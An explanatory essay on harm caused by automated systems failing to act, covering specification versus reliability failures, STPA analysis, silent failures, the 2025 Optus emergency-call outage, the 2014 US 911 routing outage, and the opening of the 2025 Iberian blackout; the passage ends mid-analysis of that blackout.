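# How automated systems harm people by failing to act

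## What it means for an automated system to harm by failing to act

An automated system can harm people by failing to do something they need. For example, a telephone exchange does not connect an emergency call, a car does not brake for a pedestrian, or the software that allots home care stops granting a disabled man his morning visit. Isaac Asimov allowed for this kind of harm in 1942, when the first law of his fictional robots forbade them to let a human come to harm through their inaction. Most of what people know about it comes from accident reports, aircraft design, and the branch of computing that deals with machines that stop responding to each other.

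An automated system's failure to act harms someone only if people have come to rely on it to act.

### A city that one program runs

Suppose a single automated system, a *city controller*, manages a city's water, power, traffic and emergency dispatch. Its work never finishes. It has to keep pumping treated water to the towers that maintain pressure in the mains, matching the grid's power supply to demand second by second, and changing the traffic signals in an order that doesn't send two streams of cars into the same junction at once. Each time someone calls for help, it has to choose a crew and send it.

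Suppose the program that controls the power grid, water supply and emergency dispatch halts at midnight. Within minutes, supply and demand on the grid no longer match and the power goes out. The water towers still feed the mains by gravity, but nothing refills them. At half past five a house catches fire. A neighbour calls the emergency number, but no program is running to pick a crew, and the fire engine leaves only after he drives to the station and bangs on the door. When the crew opens the hydrant, the tower above that street has run dry. Two people die on the upper floor. Every command the program sent was correct, and they would have lived if it had kept sending them.

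Real cities divide this work up and leave more of it to people. *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) describes smart-city programmes as covering separate subsystems, such as traffic, utilities and waste collection, and as mostly giving officials analysis rather than making decisions for them. It also sets out four tiers of autonomy. In the first, the software reports figures and a person does the work. In the second, the software proposes options and a person chooses. In the third, the software carries out routine tasks and a person handles exceptions. In the fourth, it tries out new policies and people review the results. The city controller would sit in the third tier or higher for every function at once. Some narrower systems already run with that little supervision. *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026),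 in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that automated heating, lighting and security systems serve more than 40% of commercial floor space in the United States, and that driverless taxis make their own decisions in traffic but refer doubtful ones to a small remote staff. Neither work counts pumping stations, substations or dispatch desks, so the extent of automation is much less clear for the functions where a halt would kill people soonest. The line between analysis and decision is also unclear for the simplest devices. A float switch that starts a pump when the water drops is automatic control, though nobody thinks of it as AI.

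### Disobeying the specification, or obeying it

An *omission* is a needed action that a system does not take, takes too late or stops too soon. The action counts as needed if people needed it, whether or not any design document specified it. A *care system* is an automated system on whose continued action people's safety or health depends, such as the city controller or a hospital ventilator. Whether a system is a care system depends more on people's reliance on it than on the kind of device it is. An automated power supply that is a convenience in one flat is a care system in another where someone sleeps with a breathing machine.

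Omissions have two origins. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) note in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that a service can fail because it does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The first is a *reliability failure*. In the second, a *specification failure*, the system does what its specification requires, but people come to harm because the specification left something out.

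In one possible reliability failure, the specification for the imagined city's controller correctly orders it to start a pump whenever the water in a tower falls below three metres. The water falls to two metres, but a programming error makes the controller keep using yesterday's reading, so the pump stays off.

As an example of a specification failure, suppose the designers specified that the controller must send an ambulance as soon as the caller confirms an address. A man having a stroke calls but cannot form words, so the controller keeps waiting for the address and never sends an ambulance. A tester who compared the controller's behaviour with the specification would still pass it.

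A reliability failure and a specification failure can happen on the same night. The specification requires a standby pump to start when the main pump breaks down, and an alarm to sound in the control room when the main pump reports a fault. A cable burns through and the main pump stops. The standby pump has seized up after a year of idleness and does not start. This is a reliability failure of the kind engineers call a *failure on demand*, in which a protective function does not work when needed. The main pump has no power, so it reports no fault and no alarm sounds. This is a specification failure, because the designers never required an alarm for when the pump sends no signal. The tower empties only because both failures happen, since a working standby pump would have kept the water flowing and an alarm would have brought out an engineer.

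A fault in a system's specification needs a different repair from a failure to follow the specification, and people are not equally likely to notice the two. Avižienis and colleagues point out that people may recognise a specification fault only from its consequences, and may then disagree about whether the system failed at all. An operator who followed the specification can cite that as a defence.

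The landing of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw in September 1993 is a well-documented specification failure. Thrust reversers and spoilers are dangerous in the air, so the Airbus A320's software blocked them until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. According to Thomas (2018), a safety engineer at MIT, the conditions for this included a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down in a crosswind, one side first, on a runway so wet that the wheels slid over the water without spinning up. The wheel brakes did not come on for four seconds, nor the reversers for nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as its designers intended, and Airbus afterwards lowered the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2.

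Nancy Leveson, also of MIT, concludes from accidents of this sort that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this lesson to AI. Warsaw shows that reliability is not sufficient. It is not necessary either, since a pump that shuts down every week is unreliable but may never hurt anyone if the tower above it holds several days of water.

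### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

Traditional hazard analysis breaks a system into parts, estimates how often each part will break, and combines the estimates. It has trouble with cases like Warsaw, where no part broke. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, teach a method for such cases called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls what, then asks how each command in the diagram could be unsafe, and finally looks for circumstances that would lead to unsafe commands. The third step is the useful one for omissions because it lists missing commands alongside wrong ones.

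Leveson and Thomas identify four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the command "run the pump" for a pump that lifts treated water into a tower.

| How the command is unsafe | What happens with the pump | Is it an omission? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The tower is nearly empty and the pump stays off | Yes |
| The controller gives it wrongly | The pump runs while the treatment plant is letting dirty water through | No |
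| The controller gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The pump starts an hour after the tower has run dry; or it starts before the outlet valve opens, and overheats | Yes if late |
| The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long | The pump stops with the tower a quarter full, just before the morning peak; or it runs on until the tower overflows | Yes if too soon |

Whether it is dangerous to run the pump or to leave it off depends on the context. Leveson and Thomas insist that the analyst write down the context each time, since a command that was unsafe in every context would never have been included in the design. So nobody can test for omissions by looking at the controller alone, because they also have to know the level in the tower.

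They also say that the four types are provably complete. That is easier to accept given how broad the second type is, since it includes commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. A pump that runs at a third of its speed through a heatwave therefore falls under "gives it wrongly", although for the people whom the water doesn't reach, the shortfall is an omission like any other. The same problem will arise with any service that is supplied in varying amounts.

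The handbook counts a missing command as unsafe even when a safeguard could prevent the harm. For example, Leveson and Thomas include a missing automatic brake command after an airliner lands, even though the pilots can brake by hand, because in the worst case the pilots are late or the manual system also fails. This rule matters for omissions because somebody could nearly always have stepped in, at least in principle. The handbook also warns about having two controllers work side by side on the same process. This arrangement is quick in an emergency, but each controller may leave the job to the other.

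Dobbe, following Leveson, lists what any controller needs: a goal, some means of affecting the process, feedback from it, and a model of its present state. Accidents often happen when the model doesn't match the process, because a controller in good working order can then leave out a command that is needed. At Warsaw, the software's model showed the aircraft as still flying after it had touched down. The Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson also discusses, had the opposite error. Unfolding the spacecraft's legs produced false signals in the touchdown sensors, and the engineers had not included this known behaviour in the software requirements. The software therefore registered a landing and shut down the correctly running descent engines too soon, while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

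It is harder to judge how much better STPA is than older methods. Leveson claims that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios the older methods found and many more, but she developed it. A catalogue of STPA work kept at MIT includes a 2024 evaluation by specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and other aviation bodies, who tried the method on real systems and recorded both limitations and benefits. Thomas co-wrote that one too. The four types are a way of listing commands, and an analyst can use them without believing that STPA is better than older methods.

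### When no reply comes

Computer scientists who build networked systems use the word omission more narrowly. An *omission failure* occurs when an expected message between components never arrives. *Pushing Boundaries (2024)*, a paper on how networked computers choose a leader, gives three possible causes: the source does not send the message, the destination does not receive it, or the link between them does not carry it. If the city controller orders an ambulance out and the crew's tablet sends no acknowledgement, the controller cannot distinguish between a dead tablet, an order lost on the way, and a lost acknowledgement from a crew that is already driving.

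*Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (2025), which simulates attacks on a blockchain system, treats an omission as an infinitely late reply and a crash as the omission of everything after some moment. This puts lateness and absence on one scale, which fits the ambulance well enough, since a patient who will die within ten minutes without help is no better off if the ambulance comes after an hour than if it never comes.

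In practice, it is hard to decide when to stop waiting. If a message takes at most *d* seconds in each direction and the tablet needs at most *p* seconds to answer, the reply must arrive within 2*d* + *p* seconds. With *d* at 2 and *p* at 5, if no reply has arrived after nine seconds, something has failed and the controller can try another crew. Many networks have no upper limit on delays. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, state that crashes cannot be detected reliably in such networks, because a dead machine and a slow one look alike. Any time limit is then a guess. A short limit produces *false alarms* (warnings when there is no danger), and a long one produces *missed detections* (no warning when there is danger).

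Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales distinguish a server that stops in a way its clients can detect (fail-stop) from one that stops without their knowing (fail-silent). The second is much worse for anyone who depends on the server. In a broader sense that also covers machines with people around them, a *silent failure* is one that produces no signal anyone recognises as a failure. (Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase only for a complete absence of service, whether or not anyone notices.) Recognition matters because a person who doesn't know what a screen should show can't tell that a blank one indicates a failure.

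### When stopping is safe

Designers commonly give a machine a *fallback state*, a condition it enters under uncertainty or after a fault. This state is very often a stop. In a power saw or factory press, the danger comes from motion, so cutting the power removes it. A stop is also simple to build and easy to test. The rest of a system works better when a faulty component sends nothing than when it sends wrong output, so engineers sometimes spend a lot to make sure a faulty computer halts.

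Stopping can still cause harm. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-stop system as one whose failures are all halts, to an acceptable extent, and a fail-safe system as one whose failures are all minor, meaning that the harm they do is no greater in kind than the benefit of the service. A ventilator that halts cleanly at the first sign of trouble is fail-stop but far from fail-safe.

Stopping a machine is safe only if the world stays safe without its action until someone or something else takes over. If the water tower holds 2,000 cubic metres and the district draws 400 an hour, the pump can stop for five hours before the tower is empty. Stopping is therefore safe if a repair crew arrives within two hours. If the crew can't come until morning, the designers' fallback of stopping the pump will empty the tower, even though the pump, the tower and the crew all perform as promised.

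Whether inaction is the safe default can also change from one moment to the next. When an airliner's software is in doubt during a flight, it should keep the thrust reversers shut, but once the wheels touch the runway, keeping them shut is the wrong choice. Leveson gives a milder case from the ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as it would if a thief were towing it. On the ferries, the motion of the sea triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks removed them.

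When one system stops, it can also disable other protections. In one of the 2013 airliner battery malfunctions that Leveson describes, fans and valves should have carried the smoke out of the aircraft, but the same malfunction had shut down the unit that powered their control system, so the valves could not move.

Restarting is also a fallback, and the same condition applies to it. Moe and Andrews report that in 2016 a flood of hostile network traffic overwhelmed the heating controllers of two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland. The controllers kept rebooting, and the heating stayed off for roughly a week in below-freezing weather. A reboot lasting a few minutes in June would not have harmed the tenants. The city controller would face several time limits at once, since its water system can wait some hours for a human to arrive, its grid can wait only a few seconds, and a caller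 whose house is on fire cannot wait at all.

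## Emergency calls that a telephone network did not connect

For almost 14 hours on 18 September 2025, most people who called Australia's emergency number, 000 ("Triple Zero"), on one part of the Optus mobile network could not get through. Optus is the country's second-largest telecommunications company, and its network is a care system because people who need an ambulance depend on it to connect them. The Optus board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott and published it that December. The fullest account of her findings is in articles by the trade newsletter CommsDay, which the industry society TelSoc reprinted.

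### How engineers came to lock the gateway

Working from an operations centre in Chennai, Optus's contractor Nokia was upgrading eighteen firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between parts of a network. The first fifteen upgrades succeeded, according to *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a post on Surfing Complexity, a software engineer's blog. The sixteenth firewall was at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia. Engineers can normally upgrade this type while traffic is flowing, and had done so in six earlier upgrades. This time an Optus engineer decided to isolate the firewall first, "to err on the side of caution".

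Isolating equipment is safe if someone first diverts the traffic that passes through it. In its change request, Optus asked Nokia to lock the gateway, which passes on calls from phones, but did not clearly ask it to divert the calls. Although Nokia's engineers had used a newer procedure at the same exchange a few weeks before, they chose one from 2022 that did not automatically include a diversion, and three reviewers approved it. Nokia told Optus that the work would go ahead that night and got no reply.

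Shortly after midnight, Nokia locked the primary gateway. Ordinary calls failed briefly, then worked again once phones registered with secondary gateways. Emergency calls didn't recover this way because each one needs a fresh registration. With the primary gateway locked, each phone had to determine on its own whether to try another gateway, another company's network or an older radio technology.

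Isolation was a cautious way to handle the firewall, but it put emergency callers at risk because only ordinary calls had another route that reliably took over. The fault was probably also hidden from customers, who had no reason to suspect it while their ordinary calls worked all morning.

Optus and Nokia had also split the job across two nights, for reasons Schott could not establish. They locked the gateway on the first night and planned to upgrade the firewall on the second. If nobody had noticed the failed calls, the gateway would have stayed locked for a full day, compared with about six hours if the job had been done in a single session.

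### Why phones did not switch networks

As a second protection under Australian rules, a phone that cannot attach to its own network should place an emergency call through any other network in range, which engineers call *camping on*. Ordinary calls still worked on 18 September, which shows that phones could attach to Optus, but they often could not complete emergency calls there. This may partly explain why so few phones moved to another network. Schott did not settle the question and called for an urgent investigation across the industry.

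The Optus review found one unusual setting, the *emergency inactivity timer*, which controlled how long a call kept trying to connect before the phone looked for an alternative. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that other carriers allowed between 150 and 600 seconds, while Optus allowed 10. Optus had cut the timer from 600 seconds after the regulator raised concerns about Google Pixel 6A phones running Android 12, which could not reach Triple Zero again after a failed call. The shorter timer was supposed to let these phones retry sooner. Google had meanwhile told owners to update to Android 13, which fixed the fault without any change to the timer.

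In laboratory tests, whether the 10-second timer helped calls get past a dead gateway depended on the phone and on what the network sent back. Apple phones that received a rejection within 10 seconds typically tried a second address and often got through. Those that had received nothing after 10 to 12 seconds began searching for a 3G network. Australian carriers had shut 3G down, so this search could not succeed, and only some of these phones then found another carrier, after 40 to 60 seconds. Samsung phones often tried several routes at once, but even their successful calls frequently took 40 to 60 seconds.

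Schott pointed out that people in an emergency are unlikely to stay on the line for a minute if they hear only silence. Every emergency call starts with a fresh registration, so hanging up and redialling presumably made the phone restart its search.

How much the timer mattered is uncertain. Schott's review treats it as the only significant difference between Optus and the other networks in how they handled emergency calls, but that finding comes from comparing settings. No other carrier had locked a gateway that day, so nobody could see how the same phones would have behaved with a timer of 150 or 600 seconds. Optus has since gone back to 600 seconds, though it isn't obvious why a longer wait would help, since a phone that waits longer also starts looking for another network later.

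### How many calls, and how many deaths

Callers made 605 attempts to reach Triple Zero through the affected part of the network. Of these, 455 (75%) failed and 150 connected, 84 by another path within Optus and 66 through its rivals Telstra and TPG. The number of people who could not get help was probably below 455, since some must have tried more than once. Some accounts give about 600 failures because they count every attempt as a failure. James Chisholm, a deputy secretary in the federal communications department, made this error when he told senators that the outage had stopped over 600 calls (Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*), and one of the CommsDay articles contains the same error.

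The reported number of deaths has changed over time. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* records that the first reports linked the outage to four deaths. Chisholm gave three. When the review came out, Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) gave two, and Reuters still used that number in September 2026. An older figure still appears in some articles, such as iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court*, from July 2026. Two is the best-supported number. It is a count of deaths connected with failed calls, and does not show whether an ambulance would have arrived in time.

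### Thirteen hours of warnings

The outage produced plenty of signals. The table follows the CommsDay account and, for the last two rows, Chisholm's statement.

| When | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes after the work began | An alert goes off at Nokia | Nokia puts it down to the planned work |
| About half an hour later | A second alert goes off | Optus opens an incident and asks whether the firewall work is the cause; nobody investigates |
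| After the night's work | Routine checks show more calls failing than before | The engineers miss it |
| From 10:13 am | Five customers, the last at 2:11 pm, tell Optus that they cannot reach Triple Zero | The call centre passes none of the reports on |
| 1:31 pm | The South Australian ambulance service contacts Optus | Optus makes test calls and declares a major incident at 1:51 |
| 2:20 pm | Optus knows that emergency calls are failing | It tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |
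| 2:52 pm | Optus has no full count of the failed calls | It tells the department that the outage may have affected up to 10 |
| About 3:30 pm the next day | The scale becomes clear | The department hears of it from the regulator, and afterwards from Optus |

Nobody who could fix the fault recognised it for 13 and a half hours. Fixing it then took about 50 minutes, so nearly all the harm came from slow detection.

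The engineers overlooked the alerts because they expect alarms when they take equipment out of service. An alarm during an upgrade looks the same whether the work is going well or badly. Schott was astounded that they could overlook alerts for this reason. The blogger at Surfing Complexity replied that signals in this kind of work are often ambiguous, and that the review does not show how clear these were.

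Optus also counted failed emergency calls only for the country as a whole. If the affected region made 5% of the country's emergency calls and three quarters of those failed, the national failure rate would rise by less than four percentage points, which could be mistaken for normal variation. A separate chart for South Australia would have made the failures obvious.

Customers who rang Optus correctly reported that the emergency line was broken. Call-centre staff followed a script that asked whether the caller was in immediate danger, and someone reporting a broken emergency line usually isn't. One customer ended up asking for advice on buying a new handset. Under the script, staff handled each call as one person's problem and had no reason to compare calls.

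### What the machines left out and what people left out

The machines failed to act in three ways. The network did not move emergency calls to another gateway, although it moved ordinary calls. Many phones did not switch to another carrier or switched too late, and the monitoring software raised no alarm specific to the region. People also failed to divert the calls, investigate the alerts, or pass on reports from the call centre, and nobody made a test call until 1:31 pm.

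The machines' part was either a reliability failure or a specification failure, depending on which document counts as the specification. Chisholm told the senators that the law requires carriers to get emergency calls through at all times. If the law is the specification, the network did not meet it, and this was a reliability failure. But the written procedure required Nokia to lock a gateway, and the gateway locked. Measured against that procedure, everything worked, and the fault was in the procedure itself, which had no step for diverting calls. Someone can find that error only by checking the work against the legal duty, by dialling 000.

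Schott listed at least ten mistakes and blamed them all on carelessness about an essential service and poor discipline in following procedure. The blogger at Surfing Complexity objected that this explains very little. Three reviewers missed the same absent step, and investigators would learn more by asking what made it easy to miss. Someone rated the upgrade as having no impact, which must have seemed reasonable at the time. The review doesn't explain why it did, or why Nokia chose the older procedure. Schott also counted the work of the engineers who carried out that procedure as a mistake, although they did exactly what three colleagues had approved.

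The objection is mostly right, but the blogger overstates it by claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved a departure from process. Some engineers skipped the meetings at which they should have assessed the work's impact. Nokia also rated the job as both urgent and without impact, which let it bypass a deeper engineering review. Schott called that combination unjustified. She also looked beyond individuals, reporting that the company's risk team had lacked people and authority, and that internal auditors had already found many of the same problems but could not get them fixed. She added that morale in the offshore centre seemed poor, which may discourage staff there from challenging a mistake.

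The last point conflicts with the company's response. Information Age reported that the Optus chairman, John Arthur, promised financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases" for staff the company held accountable. An engineer in Chennai who suspects an error in a customer's instructions now has another reason to worry about pointing it out.

The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet, made a different complaint, that the review obscures the main cause, the running of public infrastructure for profit. The outage alone can't settle so broad a claim. The outlet made a stronger case on a narrower point, that carriers shut down 3G without making sure older phones had another way to reach 000 in an outage. That decision involved the whole industry and came before anything the engineers did that night.

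### The counter that stopped in Colorado

A similar failure in the United States in April 2014 began without anyone touching the equipment. The company Intrado ran a centre in Englewood, Colorado, that routed emergency calls to local call centres across the country. Its software used a counter to number each call to an older type of line, and the programmers had set a maximum for the counter. IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying*, drawing on the Washington Post, gives the maximum as 40 million. When the counter reached it at 11:54 pm on 9 April, the software stopped assigning lines.

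*April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the Federal Communications Commission, describes a "silent failure" in which 81 call centres in seven states, serving more than 11 million people, lost calls for up to six hours. Over 6,600 calls never reached a call centre, though apparently nobody died as a result. A second routing centre in Miami was working throughout and could have taken over immediately, but the handover depended on the software detecting a serious fault, and it had recorded none.

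The equipment sent out several thousand alarms, the first an hour after the counter stopped. The software classed them all as minor, a default that Intrado's administrator had accepted, and grouped them into a summary that nobody acted on. Experiments have found that people who rely on automated prompts often miss problems that the prompts don't flag. Intrado's staff also lost hours on an unrelated outage in Oregon, which they mistook for part of the same fault. At about six in the morning they found the cause and switched the calls to Miami by hand, and service returned almost at once.

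Officials at some call centres in northern California did not learn that the public had been unable to reach them until FCC staff contacted them during the investigation. A failed line looks the same to a dispatcher as a night without emergencies, because no calls come in either way.

One company did detect the fault from the missing activity. TCS supplied routing instructions for Comcast's telephone customers. Each time it told Comcast where to send an emergency call, the call centre receiving the call would normally ask TCS for the caller's location, so the number of routing requests should match the number of location requests. TCS tracked both. That night its system counted far fewer location requests than routing requests and raised an alarm. TCS told Comcast, and the two companies rerouted the calls to TCS's own call centre. Comparing the two counts detects any fault that makes calls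 disappear between the routing request and the call centre, so it works even if nobody foresees a counter reaching its limit.

Intrado set up an alarm that sounds when the share of calls successfully processed over 15 minutes falls too low, whatever the cause. It also raised the counter's limit, arranged weekly checks of the counter, and changed the software so that a call one centre cannot process goes automatically to another. CenturyLink, the telephone company that held the main contracts in several of the states and had hired Intrado to serve them, later agreed to pay $16 million in a settlement with the FCC, and Intrado agreed to pay $1.4 million.

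### How often to test something that fails silently

Emergency routing is like the standby pump in the imagined city, which seized up during a year of idleness. A fault in such equipment stays hidden until someone needs or tests the equipment, so the chance that it will fail when needed depends heavily on how often people test it.

Suppose that hidden faults occur at a constant average rate λ, and that engineers test the pump at regular intervals of length *T* and immediately repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the pump works. At a time *t* after the test, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. A fire is equally likely to break out at any moment between two tests, so the probability that the pump fails when the fire comes is the average of λ*t* over the interval:

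$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

On average, a fault begins halfway between two tests, so it lasts *T*/2 before anyone finds it. With one fault every ten years and a test every year, the pump is out of order for about half a year in every ten, or 5% of the time. (Without the approximation, the figure is 4.8%.) The table shows the results for other test intervals at the same fault rate.

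| Time between tests | Chance that the equipment fails when needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 5% |
| Six months | 2.5% |
| One week | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One hour | About 6 in a million |
| 15 minutes | About 1.4 in a million |

Hourly testing helps only by finding faults sooner; it does not make the equipment less likely to break. If a repair takes a time *R*, the chance of failure becomes about λ(*T*/2 + *R*). With hourly tests, *T*/2 is 30 minutes, so Optus's 50-minute repair accounts for most of that chance.

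If Optus had made hourly test calls through each gateway, it would have found the fault after half an hour on average. With 50 minutes for the repair, the outage would have lasted 80 minutes. Calls failed at an average of about 32 an hour that day, so roughly 42 would have failed instead of 455, and probably fewer, because people make fewer calls in the middle of the night.

The formula assumes that faults arrive at random, but neither of these faults did. Intrado's counter was bound to stop at its limit from the day someone wrote the code, and anyone who looked at it could have estimated the date. Intrado's weekly check can therefore find the problem before any call fails. At Optus, people created the fault at a known minute, so the best time for a test call was the minute after. The formula also assumes that someone reads the test result. Optus's checks after the work showed more calls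 failing, but the outage continued for another half a day.

Australian rules discourage people from calling the emergency number to test their phones. Section 31 of the determination that governs emergency calls requires carriers to "take steps to minimise non-genuine calls", presumably because a test call takes up an operator whom someone else may need. Schott nevertheless recommended in her review that customers test their own phones. She acknowledged in a footnote that this contradicts the rule, and added that all the major carriers seemed to be giving the same advice.

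The formula helps show which test calls are worth an operator's time. If ten million customers each made one test call a year, operators would receive over 27,000 a day, and a hidden fault in any one phone would still go unnoticed for half a year on average. An automatic call every hour through each gateway would add only 24 calls a day per gateway. An exception for automatic tests by carriers would therefore shorten outages more than advice to customers would, and take up far less of the operators' time.

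Test calls by customers can find faults in particular phones, which an automatic call through a gateway can't. But on an ordinary day a test call goes through the home network, so it doesn't show whether the phone would find another network if the home gateway were locked. Testing that requires a simulated outage. Chisholm told the senators that the government, the industry and the University of Technology Sydney had set up a centre where engineers can simulate one, and that a new code would require the three mobile carriers to test devices and networks every six months. Such tests suit persistent faults, such as a phone continuing to search for 3G, better than brief ones. A test held at a random time every six months would have had about one chance in 300 of falling within the 14-hour Optus outage.

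### The duty to connect

The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA, 2026), took Optus to the Federal Court in July 2026. It alleges that on 1,005 occasions Optus Mobile breached its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the point where an operator takes over. The maximum penalty is $250,000 for each breach, or about $251 million in all. Optus companies paid just over $12 million in penalties for breaches relating to emergency calls in an earlier outage in November 2023. ACMA did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at 1,005, which is more than twice the number of failed calls in Schott's review.

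The announcement does not mention deaths. Under the two duties, the omission itself is the breach, so ACMA doesn't have to prove that a failed call harmed anyone. Few care systems have a duty this easy to check, because every call either reaches the operator or doesn't.

On 11 September 2026, while the case was before the court, a fault in another part of the network disrupted calls in parts of Victoria, South Australia, Tasmania and the Northern Territory for 76 minutes. The fault, attributed to a hardware failure at an exchange (iTnews, *Optus outage attributed to hardware failure at exchange*), blocked 46 emergency calls (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026). Police in Victoria made about 40 welfare checks on callers and found no one who had come to harm (The Straits Times, *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency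 calls in Australia*). Two days later the communications minister, Anika Wells, promised to make the networks more resilient but said that no infrastructure is completely resilient (CNA, *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Singtel-owned Optus outage*).

The two outages had different causes and affected different areas, so they can be compared only roughly. About 32 emergency calls an hour failed during the 2025 outage and about 36 an hour during the 2026 outage. The 2026 outage blocked a tenth as many calls because it lasted only 76 minutes.

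## Power plants that did not control voltage in the Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. The voltage had climbed so high that power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, and each disconnection pushed it higher still. The main omission came earlier, when many plants that could have held the voltage down did not do so. Most of them failed to act because Spanish rules did not require it, but some were violating the rules.

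A power plant's duty is harder to check than a telephone network's because the plant's contribution to voltage control varies from second to second. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published the fullest account of the blackout, a 472-page final report, in March 2026. ENTSO-E's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), gives the report's main findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the report in more detail.

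### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage pushes current through a wire, much as pressure pushes water through a pipe. Spain's largest transmission lines nominally run at 400 kilovolts (kV). Excessive voltage can break down the insulation in transformers and other equipment.

The grid carries alternating current, which reverses direction a hundred times a second. Coils and long wires store some energy during part of each cycle and return it in the next part. Engineers call this back-and-forth exchange *reactive power* and measure it in megavars (Mvar). It does no lasting work, unlike the *active power*, measured in megawatts (MW), that runs lamps and motors. But it has a strong effect on voltage. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. For a small change Δ*Q* in reactive power, the change in voltage is approximately

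$$\Delta V \approx \frac{X\,\Delta Q}{V}$$

where *X* measures how strongly the connection to the rest of the grid resists changes in current. With *V* at 400 kV and *X* at 16 ohms, the loss of 100 Mvar of absorption raises the local voltage by 4 kV.

A transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. The amount it supplies depends on its voltage, and the amount it absorbs depends on the current. A heavily loaded line absorbs more than it supplies, but under light load the balance reverses and the voltage rises. High voltage is therefore a typical problem on mild days with low demand.

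Grid operators can lower the voltage by switching on a *shunt reactor*, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. They can also use power plants, which can continuously adjust how much reactive power they absorb. A plant in voltage control mode measures the voltage and absorbs more reactive power as it rises. A plant at a *fixed power factor* keeps its reactive power in constant proportion to its active power, whatever the voltage.

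The table compares fixed power factor and voltage control modes for an imaginary solar plant. At a fixed power factor, the plant absorbs 1 Mvar for every 10 MW it generates. In voltage control mode, it absorbs 1 Mvar for every kilovolt above 400 kV.

| Grid voltage | Plant's output | Absorbed at a fixed power factor | Absorbed in voltage control mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 kV | 100 MW | 10 Mvar | 10 Mvar |
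| 425 kV | 100 MW | 10 Mvar | 25 Mvar |
| 425 kV | 50 MW | 5 Mvar | 25 Mvar |

In the last row, the plant at a fixed power factor has halved the reactive power it absorbs when the grid needs it to absorb more. This does more harm than absorbing a constant amount regardless of voltage.

### The hours before the collapse

Red Eléctrica, the company that operates Spain's transmission grid, decides each day which conventional plants must run to control voltage. It chose ten for 28 April, two of them in the south-west, according to a Spanish government committee's report from June 2025. One of those two broke down at 7:47 pm on 27 April. Red Eléctrica kept another plant running for two hours after midnight to control voltage in Andalusia, but the committee records no replacement for the middle of the day, when solar output is highest.

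From about nine in the morning, the voltage varied more than usual. Twice after noon the grid began to oscillate, with power flows and voltages rising and falling every few seconds. The panel traced the first oscillation, at 12:03, to power electronics in southern Spain. During it, the voltage at one substation in Extremadura swung by nearly 33 kV. In the second, at 12:19, regions of the European grid sped up and slowed down against each other. Each oscillation lasted three to five minutes.

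Red Eléctrica damped the oscillations by cutting exports and connecting more transmission lines, adding ten circuits between late morning and 12:25. This was the standard remedy, but it meant each line carried less current, which raised the voltage. Operators had also switched off eight shunt reactors while the voltage was dipping. They switched five on between 12:26 and 12:28, when the voltage was rising again.

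At 12:26 the grid operator arranged for a gas plant in the south to start up and control voltage. It was the quickest one available but needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed at 12:33.

### Ninety seconds

The voltage had settled below 420 kV by 12:32, then began to rise across the whole grid. The first row of the table comes from the government committee, and most of the other rows come from Power Magazine.

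| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | The voltage at the Olmedilla substation climbs from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds |
| Same minute | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar units reduce theirs by 208 MW or disconnect; local networks draw 317 MW more from the grid, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and with it 355 MW of generation |
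| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, a further 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar. By the formula above, with *X* again at 16 ohms, losing that absorption would raise the voltage nearby by 6.6 kV. The committee found that, three seconds later, several points on the grid exceeded 430 kV.

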